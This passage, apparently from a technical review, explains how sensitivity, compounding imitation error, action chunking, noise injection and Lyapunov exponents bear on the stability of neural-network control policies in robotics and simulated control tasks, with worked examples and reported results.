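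The case for low sensitivity is strong when a policy's actions jump, because tiny measurement errors near a jump can flip the action back and forth, which engineers call chattering. *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* constructs discontinuous controllers that tolerate measurement errors, but only if the errors are small and don't fluctuate much.

### Limiting sensitivity in experiments

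*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. An unconstrained network learned sharp boundaries at which the torque flips direction. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 scored almost as well (−157 against −153, where zero is perfect). But with a delay of 0.1 seconds, or with small adversarial changes to the policy's readings, only the constrained policy could hold the pendulum upright.

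Tightening the limit to 3 made the closed loop worse. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the swing-up task, whose best policy is known to have sharp boundaries, so a very smooth network can't approximate it well. Balancing an upright pendulum, like stabilizing any unstable plant, also requires some minimum sensitivity.

Their second test, the video game Pong, showed that how the limit is imposed also matters. Under spectral normalisation, a common method that limits each layer separately, no policy with a limit of 20 or less learned to win. At a limit of 20, these policies lost by almost 19 points on average in a game played to 21. A more flexible design with a limit of 5 won by 17.5 points. The losing networks had measured Lipschitz constants of at least 6, which made them more sensitive than the winning design, so low sensitivity can't explain their failure. Limiting each layer separately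 had excluded good policies as well as oversensitive ones.

### Bounds that use more information

An engineer can limit each of the policy's partial derivatives (how much one action changes with one reading) instead of setting a single limit for the whole policy. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, use these limits to certify stability. The plant must already be stable, or an existing controller must stabilise it first. The engineer chooses a lower and an upper limit for every partial derivative, and a semidefinite program (an efficiently solvable kind of optimisation over matrices) searches for an energy function that proves stability for every policy within the limits. The certificate doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds during and after training as long as the policy stays within the limits.

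The scalar plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) shows why knowing the sign of the policy's slope helps. If the slope can be positive or negative, its size must stay below 0.5 to guarantee stability. If it is never positive, the limit rises to 1.5. Jin and Lavaei found improvements of a similar size in two simulated problems, flying aircraft in formation and controlling generators to keep a power grid at its proper frequency.

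| What the certificate uses | Largest certified Lipschitz constant, aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which readings each controller ignores | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of each response | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The signs came from observing the policies during training, so the last row applies only while a policy keeps responding in the same directions, though the method tolerates a small margin the other way. In the power grid, the policy trained without any limit at first did slightly better than the one trained within the certified bounds. After about 500 training rounds, the unlimited policy's performance began to fall, and it eventually destabilised the grid, while its Lipschitz constant kept growing.

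Such a certificate may cover only states near the target. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (Talukder and Kumar, 2021) searches for the largest Lipschitz constant compatible with a region of attraction inside a given safe set. The policy is u = Kx + π_ρ(x), a linear controller plus a network whose output is zero at the target. The search begins with a Lipschitz limit of zero and a region that contains only the target. Each round enlarges both by a fixed amount, then adjusts the matrix K and the Lyapunov function until the proof works again. The search stops when it finds no proof or reaches a preset number of rounds.

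Because the linear part already stabilises the plant, the limit applies only to what the network adds to it. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), a linear part of −0.3x leaves x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) plus the network's output. This system has a gain of 5, so the network's Lipschitz constant must stay below 0.2. A more sensitive linear part, −1.1x, cancels the growth entirely and raises the network's limit to 1.

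In Talukder and Kumar's worked example, a nonlinear plant with two state variables and slightly uncertain parameters, the Lipschitz constant of the policy's linear part rose from about 3.2 to 3.8 as the limit on the network's constant rose from 0 to 1.1. A standard linear quadratic regulator for the same plant has a constant of about 1. The search stopped at 1.1 because it had completed its 20 rounds, so the true limit may be higher. The trained network's constant was only 0.82. In 40 simulations, the policy's median score was about 5 percent better than that of the regulator, which had no guaranteed region.

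### A policy that looked robust

Low sensitivity can mislead even when a policy learns it rather than having it imposed. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) examines robot policies that learn from human demonstrations with noisy readings of an object's position. These policies learn to discount the readings. The paper compares a plain neural network with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. Both are tested on two simulated tasks, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg, with 200 demonstrations each.

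To measure open-loop sensitivity, Malili took 200 states from the early part of the demonstrations, shifted the object's reported position by 5 mm in each direction, and recorded how much the policy's action changed. Dividing this change by the change for a policy trained without noise gives a ratio α, which is 1 if the two policies respond equally to the shift and 0 if the tested policy does not respond at all.

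The values of α follow a simple formula. Human demonstrators steer the robot's arm towards the object, so the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is. The policy combines this clue with the reading and weights each by its reliability, which gives

α = V/(V + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the training readings and V is the variance of the clue's error. For diffusion policies on the can task, that error is about 7 mm, so noise of 12 mm gives α = 49/(49 + 144) ≈ 0.25. After estimating V from policies trained at 12 mm, Malili predicted α in ten other cases with an average error of 0.025.

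If α is 0.25, a false reading should lose three quarters of its effect. Malili tested this in closed loop by shifting every reading by 10 mm for a whole episode and measuring how far the gripper's aim moved. In all fifteen noise-trained policies that met the study's criteria for a fair test, the aim moved more than α predicted. Eight policies followed the false reading fully or almost fully, and the other seven fell between that and α's prediction. Malili's advance prediction that all fifteen would follow it fully was only partly right.

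A crude model shows how the loop undoes the protection of a less sensitive policy. At each step, the arm moves to (1 − α) × its current position + α × the reading. Suppose the arm starts at the object's true position, α = 0.25, and the reading is always 10 mm off. The arm is then off by 2.5 mm after one step, then 4.4, 5.8 and 6.8 mm, approaching 10 mm. In the demonstrations, the arm's position contained independent information about the object because the demonstrators could see it, but once the policy moves the arm, the position mostly reflects the policy's own earlier outputs. A low α only delays the error, and it delays the approach to a correctly reported object just as much.

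Diffusion policies gave the readings the least weight because their clue was about twice as precise as the plain network's (an error of 7 mm, compared with 15 mm). Doing so also hurt their performance the most. The table shows how often they succeeded at the can task when their readings were perfect.

| Noise in training | α | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
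| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The policy that looked most robust in open loop was therefore the most fragile in closed loop. Even with 12 mm of noise in the readings during the test, none of the noise-trained diffusion settings in the original comparison beat the policy trained on clean data. For the plain network, success depended only weakly on α, but noise training did help it cope with noisy readings on the nut task.

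Malili predicted the success rates in the rows for 9 and 18 mm before running those policies, using their measured α and a curve drawn through the other four rows. The predictions were 76.0 and 40.2 percent, and the results were 75.8 and 37.5 percent.

That is a good forecast, but it doesn't establish that low α *causes* failure. In this test, α always fell as training noise rose, and a curve based on the noise level alone predicts success equally well. The delay in the crude model is a likely cause, but Malili checked for it only in the plain network. There, moving the real object shifted the aim almost exactly as much as a false reading did, and the policies that seemed partly protected were also slow to follow the real object. All the results come from simulations with artificial Gaussian noise and only two training runs per setting. Separating the effect of α from that of training noise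 would require policies with different α at the same noise level. Malili suggests obtaining these by varying the number of demonstrations.

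## Why does a controller that copies an expert drift off course?

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, which may be a human operator or an existing controller. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output the action that the expert took in each recorded state. But the recordings cover only states that the expert visited. A small error takes the plant to a slightly different state, which the recordings cover less well, so the next error may be larger. Researchers call this compounding error.

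Early theory suggested that the damage was limited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that, on the expert's states, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Over H steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is at most Hε. After a mistake the policy may do everything wrong, but that ruins at most H steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore at most

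H × Hε = H²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is one ruined step. Doubling the task's length quadruples the bound.

This argument counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. That makes sense for a chess move, but a network that should steer by 3 degrees will output something like 3.0001. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable even in a very easy case, where the expert's action is a gently sloping function of one number between 0 and 1 and the recordings contain no noise. With n samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of matching the expert exactly is still zero, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but it introduces small action errors of its own, which can also compound.

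With continuous actions, drift depends on the size of the imitator's errors and the stability of the loop it forms with the plant. If that loop has incremental input-to-state stability, with constants C and ρ, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, then the imitator's control cost exceeds the expert's by at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the imitator's total action error on the expert's states. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the task. However, a loop that is stable under the expert may be unstable under a close copy.

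### Two plants with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues demonstrate this with a pair of linear plants that have a parameter μ, set here to 1/2. Each plant has two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u and v:

Plant A: p(t+1) = 1.5p + 0.75q + u,  q(t+1) = −0.75p + v

Plant B: p(t+1) = −0.875p + 0.75q + u,  q(t+1) = v

Without control, both plants return to zero. Each has its own expert:

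Expert A: u = −1.5p − 0.75q,  v = 0.75p

Expert B: u = 0.875p − 0.75q,  v = 0

Each expert brings its own plant to zero in one step from any state, so nobody could ask for a more stable loop.

Suppose every demonstration starts with p = 0. Both experts then apply u = −0.75q and v = 0, and both plants go to zero and stay there. The two plants produce identical recordings, so it is impossible to tell from any number of them which plant is being controlled. The recordings also contain no information about how the expert responds when p is not zero.

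A linear imitator that matches the recordings must have the form u = ap − 0.75q and v = bp, where training leaves a and b free. Any deviation in p then evolves as

p(t+1) = (1.5 + a)p in plant A,  p(t+1) = (a − 0.875)p in plant B.

For stability, both factors must lie between −1 and 1. But they always differ by 2.375, and the interval is only 2 wide. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875. Any other choice makes one of the plants worse. A deviation of 0.001 therefore grows to 0.97 in 40 steps in at least one of the two plants. (The paper states a slightly weaker bound, 1 + μ/4, which is 1.125 here.)

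The learner can't both match the demonstrations and be sure of stability. A policy that always outputs zero would keep both plants stable, but at q = 1 its action would differ from the expert's by 0.75.

So far nothing pushes p away from zero, and a linear expert is easy to copy exactly. The full construction therefore adds a second region of states, where the expert's action follows a curve that a learner can only approximate from finitely many samples. Half of the demonstrations start there. From these states, the expert brings p to exactly zero at the next step, but the imitator leaves a small nonzero p, which the unstable loop then magnifies.

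### How fast the error must grow

The general theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed kind. Let εₙ be the rate at which the error on the expert's states shrinks with the number n of demonstrations, L the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M a limit on how sharply its slope changes. For any algorithm that returns such policies, there is a plant with a stable expert for which the expected extra cost is at least a constant times

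min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

The plant is stable both without control and under the expert's control. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 7 after 40 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. The proof guarantees growth only up to the second term. Below that limit, halving the training error delays a given deviation by only about 14 steps.

The theorem applies to every method that learns from the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the cost function. It doesn't apply to a learner that knows the plant, because such a learner could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the plant. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every imitator drifts exponentially.

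If the plant may be unstable without control, the bound rises to 2ᴴεₙ, up to a constant ceiling. No policy can avoid this, even with memory, randomness or sudden jumps. The proof needs many state variables (43 for a task of 100 steps), but their number grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

Better data can remove the problem, even for an unstable plant. Suppose the expert's loop is stable and the demonstrated states spread smoothly over a region in every direction, instead of lying on a line like p = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of behaviour cloning with smooth policies then grows only in proportion to H. The result depends on matching the expert throughout a small ball around each demonstrated state. If the action error within a ball of radius r is at most (1 − ρ)r/C, the errors can never add up to a deviation of more than r, so the imitator stays within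 the balls where it matches the expert.

Policies outside the theorem's class can also escape, at least in simple cases. Take a plant that is either x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = −1.2x(t) + u(t), where the learner doesn't know which. Under u = kx the two possible loop factors differ by 2.4, so at least one of them is unstable. But several less conventional policies succeed:

- A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings either plant to zero within two steps. At worst, the state first grows to 2.4 times its size.
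- A policy with memory can work out the plant's sign from the last state and action, then cancel it.
- A policy that picks one of the two actions by a coin toss at each step eventually reaches zero. After ten steps it has failed to do so only once in 1,024 runs, but in that run the state is more than 6,000 times its original size.
- A policy without memory or randomness can choose the sign according to the size of x, using bands that become ever narrower towards zero. If the sign is wrong in one band, the state grows into the next, where the sign is right. This policy jumps infinitely often near zero, so it isn't smooth.

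These are illustrations rather than practical controllers, but two popular techniques in robot learning also fall outside the class of controllers the theorem covers. The randomness in a diffusion policy's actions can depend on the state, and action chunking makes the current action depend on an earlier state.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested both techniques on a nonlinear version of plant A with four state variables and a milder instability (μ = 1/8). They trained on 8,192 demonstrations and ran the policies for up to 32 steps, measuring how far one variable strayed from zero, where the expert keeps it. During behaviour cloning, the error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in closed loop rose. Diffusion policies deviated less than a plain network, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the deviation further, to the point that it did not grow exponentially. Random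 actions, which don't copy the expert at all, kept the variable closer to zero than any learned policy did, because errors in this plant die out if nothing feeds them back.

Noise in training is another reason a low training loss is a poor guide to a controller's performance. Each training step adjusts the network using a small random batch of data, so its weights never quite settle. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2024) found that these adjustments barely changed the behaviour cloning loss but made the reward over long runs swing sharply. They traced the swings to unstable closed loops that magnified tiny changes in the policy. Lyapunov exponents, covered in the next section, can measure this sensitivity.

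### Why long action chunks can restore stability

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) argues that less frequent feedback is safer if errors die out in the plant on their own but grow through a badly learned feedback policy. Engineers usually distrust open-loop control because the policy can't correct errors that it doesn't observe.

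The pair of plants shows how this works. Suppose that a network has learned expert A's policy exactly but is controlling plant B, which the demonstrations can't rule out. If it reads the state at every step, each step multiplies p by −2.375. Now let it output a chunk, consisting of the actions that expert A would take in plant A. From p = 1 and q = 0, these are u = −1.5 and v = 0.75, followed by zeros, since plant A would already be at zero. In plant B, p instead goes to −2.375 and then to 2.64. After that, no further actions arrive and p shrinks by 12.5 percent a step. From the second step on, its size is

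|p| ≈ 3.45 × 0.875ᵗ.

After nine steps this is 1.04, and after ten it is 0.91. The loop is therefore unstable with chunks of nine actions but stable with chunks of ten, even though the network has learned the wrong expert. The deviation still rises to 2.64 times its original size within the first chunk, which could be enough to cross a safety boundary.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. The plant must have incremental input-to-state stability without control, and the policy must stabilise some imagined plant, which need not resemble the real one. (In the example, plant A is the imagined plant.) The loop with chunks is then stable if the chunk length ℓ satisfies

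ℓ > log(K)/log(1/ρ),

where ρ is the plant's own contraction rate and K depends on the stability constant C and the policy's Lipschitz constant. The example has the same form, since log(3.45)/log(1/0.875) is 9.3. The required length grows only with the logarithm of K, so fairly short chunks may be enough. Once the loop is stable, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

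The policy has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. A policy that predicts ten actions, applies one and then reads the state again gains nothing from this theorem. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tool hang, a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the network to predict further ahead had a smaller and less lasting effect. The policies read the exact state and copied a deterministic expert, so neither missing information nor inconsistent demonstrations can explain the improvement.

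Chunking fails on a plant that is unstable without control, because an error made early in a chunk keeps growing until the policy next reads the state. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Robot arms are usually better suited to chunking because the policy only outputs target positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. The policy therefore controls the arm and its low-level controller together, and Zhang and colleagues expect this combined plant to be stable.

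### A rival explanation for the success of chunks

Action chunking may work for other reasons, so its success doesn't prove that the plant damps errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked policies with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

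Their theory needs a weaker assumption than contraction, namely that the plant doesn't magnify gaps between states or actions. Let the policy's Lipschitz constant be 1. If a policy acts on the current state, a gap of e between two trajectories can change the action by e, so the gap can double at each step and reach 2ᴴ times its original size. If the policy outputs k actions at once, the gap can change each of them by e, so it grows to at most (k + 1)e over the whole chunk. The growth over H steps is then at most

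(k + 1)^(H/k).

For ten steps and a chunk of ten actions, the factor is 11 instead of 1,024. Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for delayed policies. They conclude that chunks help mainly because the policy acts on earlier states, which have drifted less, rather than because it makes fewer decisions.

Pauses in human demonstrations add a complication unrelated to drift. In a drawer-opening task, demonstrators tended to pause for several steps after reaching the handle. A policy that reads only the current observation can't tell how long the pause has lasted, so it learns to start pulling with some probability at each step. Chunked and delayed policies can both reproduce the pause.

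The table gives success rates in percent for the best chunk length or delay that Lazzati and colleagues found. In the last column, the policy draws a random delay at every step and applies an action from the chunk it predicted that many steps earlier.

| Simulated tasks | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
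| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Moving a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Tool hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay works as well as chunks on the Libero tasks but much worse on tool hang. A random delay recovers most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an ensemble effect. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from several earlier observations, and using all these predictions makes the policy more robust than relying on one.

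Both theories assume something about how the plant treats errors, and neither paper measured it state by state.

### Testing the assumption on twelve tasks

In October 2026, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) reported such a measurement for twelve simulated manipulation tasks, including lifting a block, tool hang, making coffee and opening a kitchen cabinet. The open-loop test works as follows:

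1. Start from a recorded state and replay the recorded actions.
2. Return to the same state and add random noise to the part of the first action that moves the gripper from place to place. The typical size of the noise equals the trained policy's own action error on held-out demonstrations.
3. Replay the remaining actions unchanged, and record the distance between the two runs at each step.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the distance. Its slope λ is the growth rate per step, positive if the deviation grows and negative if it shrinks.

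Goyal averaged the slope over eight noisy runs from each state. A state counts as stable if the fitted deviation at least halves over the window and unstable if it at least doubles, provided the average slope is large compared with its statistical uncertainty. All other states are unresolved. Here are the percentages of stable, unstable and unresolved states from the demonstrations of four tasks.

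| Task | Steps in the fit | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 24 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| Lift | 8 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Tool hang | 24 | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 |
| Tool hang | 8 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 24 | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 |
| Coffee | 8 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Open cabinet | 24 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 |
| Open cabinet | 8 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 74.4 |

Stable states were rare in all twelve tasks, making up at most 5.5 percent of the demonstration states with a 24-step window and 6.2 percent with an 8-step window. Most states were unresolved over 24 steps because the deviation changed too little, not because the measurement was too noisy. The median growth rate ranged from 0.007 to 0.026 per step across tasks. At those rates, a deviation grows by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 over 24 steps.

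The unstable share depends heavily on the window because the deviation typically rises over the first few steps and then levels off. Suppose it grows steadily to 2.5 times its initial size over six steps and then stays there. A line through the first eight readings has a slope of 0.14, well above the threshold of ln(2)/8 = 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. A line through 24 readings has a slope of 0.027, just below the threshold of ln(2)/24 = 0.029, so the same state counts as unresolved. The unstable shares of 21.1 and 69.7 percent for the lift task therefore each apply only to the window used to measure them.

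A deviation that levels off still conflicts with the theory of Zhang and colleagues, which requires it to shrink exponentially. A plausible explanation for the leveling off is that each action commands a movement relative to the arm's current position, so one wrong movement displaces the arm and replaying the remaining movements keeps it displaced. Growth in the first few steps is weaker evidence against the theory, because the constant C in its definition of stability allows a temporary rise like that of the knocked pole, and because the distance Goyal measured may omit part of the state, such as velocity.

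The growth rate also varied widely within each task. For the lift task over 24 steps, the middle 90 percent of demonstration states had rates from −0.012 to 0.184. A single contraction rate for the whole plant therefore describes these tasks poorly. An arm moving freely and an arm pressing a part into a hole probably respond to errors differently.

Goyal then tested whether the policy corrects an error when it can respond. For the ten tasks with a trained policy, the policy read the state again and chose a new action at every step after the noisy one. The runs with and without the noisy action used the same random numbers, so the policy's own randomness wouldn't cause them to differ. States where the deviation clearly shrank were again rare, with only 3 to 88 of these stable states per task against hundreds that were not stable. Almost no states had a deviation that grew in open loop but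 shrank when the policy replanned. Replanning often removed the clear growth, but usually left the state unresolved rather than stable.

These results undermine the assumptions that plants reliably absorb small errors during a chunk and that policies reliably correct them afterwards. But Goyal measured how one error spreads, not whether the robot completes its task. A deviation of a few millimetres may be harmless in open space but ruin an insertion. Each test also contained only one injected error, so the results don't show how errors from successive chunks add up. A short chunk may end while the deviation is still rising, but that alone doesn't show that a longer chunk would work better. All the tasks were simulated, and the noise affected only the gripper's movement from place to place, not its rotation or grip.

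### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions before they reach the plant, so that the demonstrations show how the expert recovers from errors. The noise pushes the plant off course, the expert responds, and the recording pairs each disturbed state with the action the expert chose, without the noise.

Suppose noise moves p to 0.1 in either of the two plants while q is zero. Expert A responds with u = −0.15 and expert B with u = 0.0875, so one such recording is enough to identify which expert the learner is copying. A linear imitator that matches the recording has the correct slope a.

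The method works on plants that are unstable without control, where chunks fail, as long as the expert's loop is stable and both the plant and the policies are smooth. For noise of size σ, up to a limit that depends on this smoothness, Zhang and colleagues prove that

squared deviation over the task ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × squared training error.

The growth with H is linear instead of exponential. Because σ² is in the denominator, more noise gives a better guarantee until σ reaches the limit.

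The noise and the imitator's errors both enter the plant through the actions, so the noise moves the state furthest in the directions where the loop magnifies action errors most. The recordings therefore contain the most information about those directions. The noise doesn't have to push the state in every direction, because the imitator's errors also have little effect in directions where the noise barely moves the state.

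When noise is added to the expert's actions during demonstrations, the recorded action must be the one the expert chose, because a network trained on the noisy action also learns the noise. Some demonstrations, half of them in the theorem, should contain no noise, because noise in a nonlinear plant shifts the average path away from the one the expert would normally follow. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on noisy runs can be left with an error that more data of the same kind is very unlikely to remove.

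In tests on HalfCheetah with a trained network as the expert, sufficiently strong noise brought the imitator's performance up to that of two more laborious methods, DAgger and DART. DAgger repeatedly runs the learned policy and records what the expert would have done in the states it reached. DART repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors. The simpler method collects all its data once, before training. Even noise of about 0.4 on motor commands that range from −1 to 1 helped, but training on the noisy commands was catastrophic. The share of noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Noise also helped on tool hang, where the plant suits chunking, although, unlike chunking, it requires new demonstrations.

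Unlike the noise in Malili's experiments, noise in the expert's actions leaves the policy's readings accurate, so there is no reason for the policy to give them less weight.

The method is riskier on real machines than in simulation, because every useful disturbance pushes the machine away from where the expert wants it. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. A person steering a car near a barrier would also object to having noise added to the steering. Noise also can't teach the controller a recovery that the expert doesn't know how to make.

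Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and the recoveries from them, because the diffusion policies in that study learned from undisturbed demonstrations and rarely reduced an injected error. But the study included no policies trained with noise. Running the same test on two policies that differ only in whether their demonstrations contained noise would show whether training with noise makes a policy reduce injected errors on these tasks.

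## Do policies trained by reinforcement learning behave chaotically?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert to copy. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, the total reward over a run. A reward for walking typically depends on the robot's posture and speed, so a policy can earn a high return whether or not two nearly identical runs stay close together. In simulated walking and running, the gap between such runs usually grows exponentially, even while the robot keeps walking.

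### Lyapunov exponents

Let e(t) be the gap between two runs of the same loop that start in almost the same state. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which this gap grows:

λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln(‖e(t)‖/‖e(0)‖),

where the initial gap e(0) shrinks to zero first and then t goes to infinity. For a linear loop with one state variable, λ₁ is the logarithm of the size of the loop factor. A factor of 0.8 gives −0.22, and a factor of 1.1 gives 0.095. In a nonlinear loop the factor changes from state to state, and λ₁ averages its logarithm along the trajectory.

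A loop with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents. The loop stretches a tiny ball of starting states in some directions and squeezes it in others, forming an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. The maximal exponent is the growth rate of the fastest-growing axis, and the sum of all the exponents, λ_Σ, is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) classifies loops by the signs of the maximal exponent and the sum.

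| Maximal exponent λ₁ | Sum λ_Σ | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable |

In a chaotic loop, the ellipsoid gets longer while its volume shrinks, and it has to fold because the trajectories stay in a bounded region. Two runs separate until they are about as far apart as that region allows. The signs of the exponents alone don't prove that the trajectories stay bounded. If each step multiplies one variable by 1.1 and another by 0.5, the exponents are 0.095 and −0.69. These signs match the middle row, but the first variable grows without bound.

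Watching two runs drift apart gives a poor estimate of λ₁, because the gap stops growing once it is as wide as the region. Young and Pugeault therefore used a standard method that keeps the gaps small. For each state variable, they added one deviation of size 0.0001 to the starting state, then ran the simulation for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they recorded how much each deviation had grown, reset its size, and made the deviations perpendicular to each other again, because they would otherwise all line up with the direction of fastest growth. A deviation that grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in ten steps contributes ln(5)/10, or 0.16 per step. They repeated this from 20 starting states and averaged the results.

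The exponent λ₁ is easier to interpret as a time. A deviation of size d reaches size D after roughly ln(D/d)/λ₁ steps, so at 0.19 per step a deviation of 0.0001 reaches order one in about 50 steps. Order one is a loose standard, because the state mixes metres, radians and speeds. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only 12 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses 1/λ₁, called the Lyapunov time, as the horizon of useful prediction. Here the Lyapunov time is about five steps, in which a deviation grows by a factor of 2.7. With a precise starting measurement, the real horizon is several times longer.

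### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault believe they were the first to measure the full set of exponents for trained networks on continuous control tasks. They trained networks with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, using three random seeds for each combination. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the plant. The tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up first, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. For comparison, they measured each plant with a controller that does nothing.

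With no actions, the maximal Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task, so small deviations neither grew nor shrank exponentially. Any clearly positive exponent therefore came from the policy's feedback. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced stable control loops, whereas Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic ones in which the state kept circling in a region of high reward. On all four walker and cheetah tasks, including standing still, every algorithm produced a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents.

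Young and Pugeault suggest that the difference comes from the reward. In the simple tasks, the reward is high only when the system stays at a fixed position, so a good policy has to bring the system back when it deviates. A reward for walking, by contrast, leaves much of the system's state unconstrained.

In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled a simulated walker. The runs differed only in the torso's starting angle, which was shifted by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The simulator and the policy contained no randomness, yet the runs separated clearly after about 50 steps and produced noticeably different returns.

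In earlier work, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) reported only the maximal Lyapunov exponent, for policies trained on seven simulated systems without friction or contacts. Averaged over three algorithms, the exponent was negative for a two-link arm, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and positive for four harder systems with several links and fewer motors than joints, such as a cart with two poles. Growth was measured only until the policy reached its goal, usually several hundred steps, so a positive value means that the swing-up was sensitive to small changes. Nearby trajectories may still converge once the poles are upright. The exponents also come from continuous-time equations, so their sizes aren't comparable with the per-step figures above.

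### Penalising divergence during training

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos with a regulariser, an extra penalty in the training loss. Dreamer V3 trains its policy on runs imagined by its model, whose predictions are partly random, so repeating a prediction from the same state gives a slightly different future. The regulariser generates three futures over a short horizon and penalises the variance among them, which pushes the policy towards actions that keep the futures similar. The table shows the average maximal exponents and the average returns, out of a possible 1,000.

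| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

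Only the point mass became stable. On the swing-up task, the exponent rose. The time for a deviation of 0.0001 to reach order one increased only slightly on the walking task, from 57 steps to 66, but much more for the standing walker, from 55 steps to 141.

Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The regularised policies did better than plain Dreamer V3 in four tasks and about the same in the other two. The four included the swing-up task, where the exponent λ₁ had risen, but not the standing walker, where it had fallen most. So the regulariser seems to help with noise, but the change in λ₁ doesn't reliably predict where it helps. That isn't very surprising, since λ₁ describes the effect of one vanishingly small deviation, while the test noise was substantial and was added at every step.

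### Fine-tuning towards a reference trajectory

Two years later, Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, changed the reward instead. Their method, Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning, starts from a policy that already performs its task:

1. Run the policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest return as a reference trajectory.
2. At each step of further training, find the point on the reference that is closest to the current observation. The next point on the reference is the target.
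3. Reward the policy according to the distance d between its next observation and that target. The reward is 1/(1 + κ²d²), where κ² is 17/3.
4. Train on this reward alone, without the original task reward.

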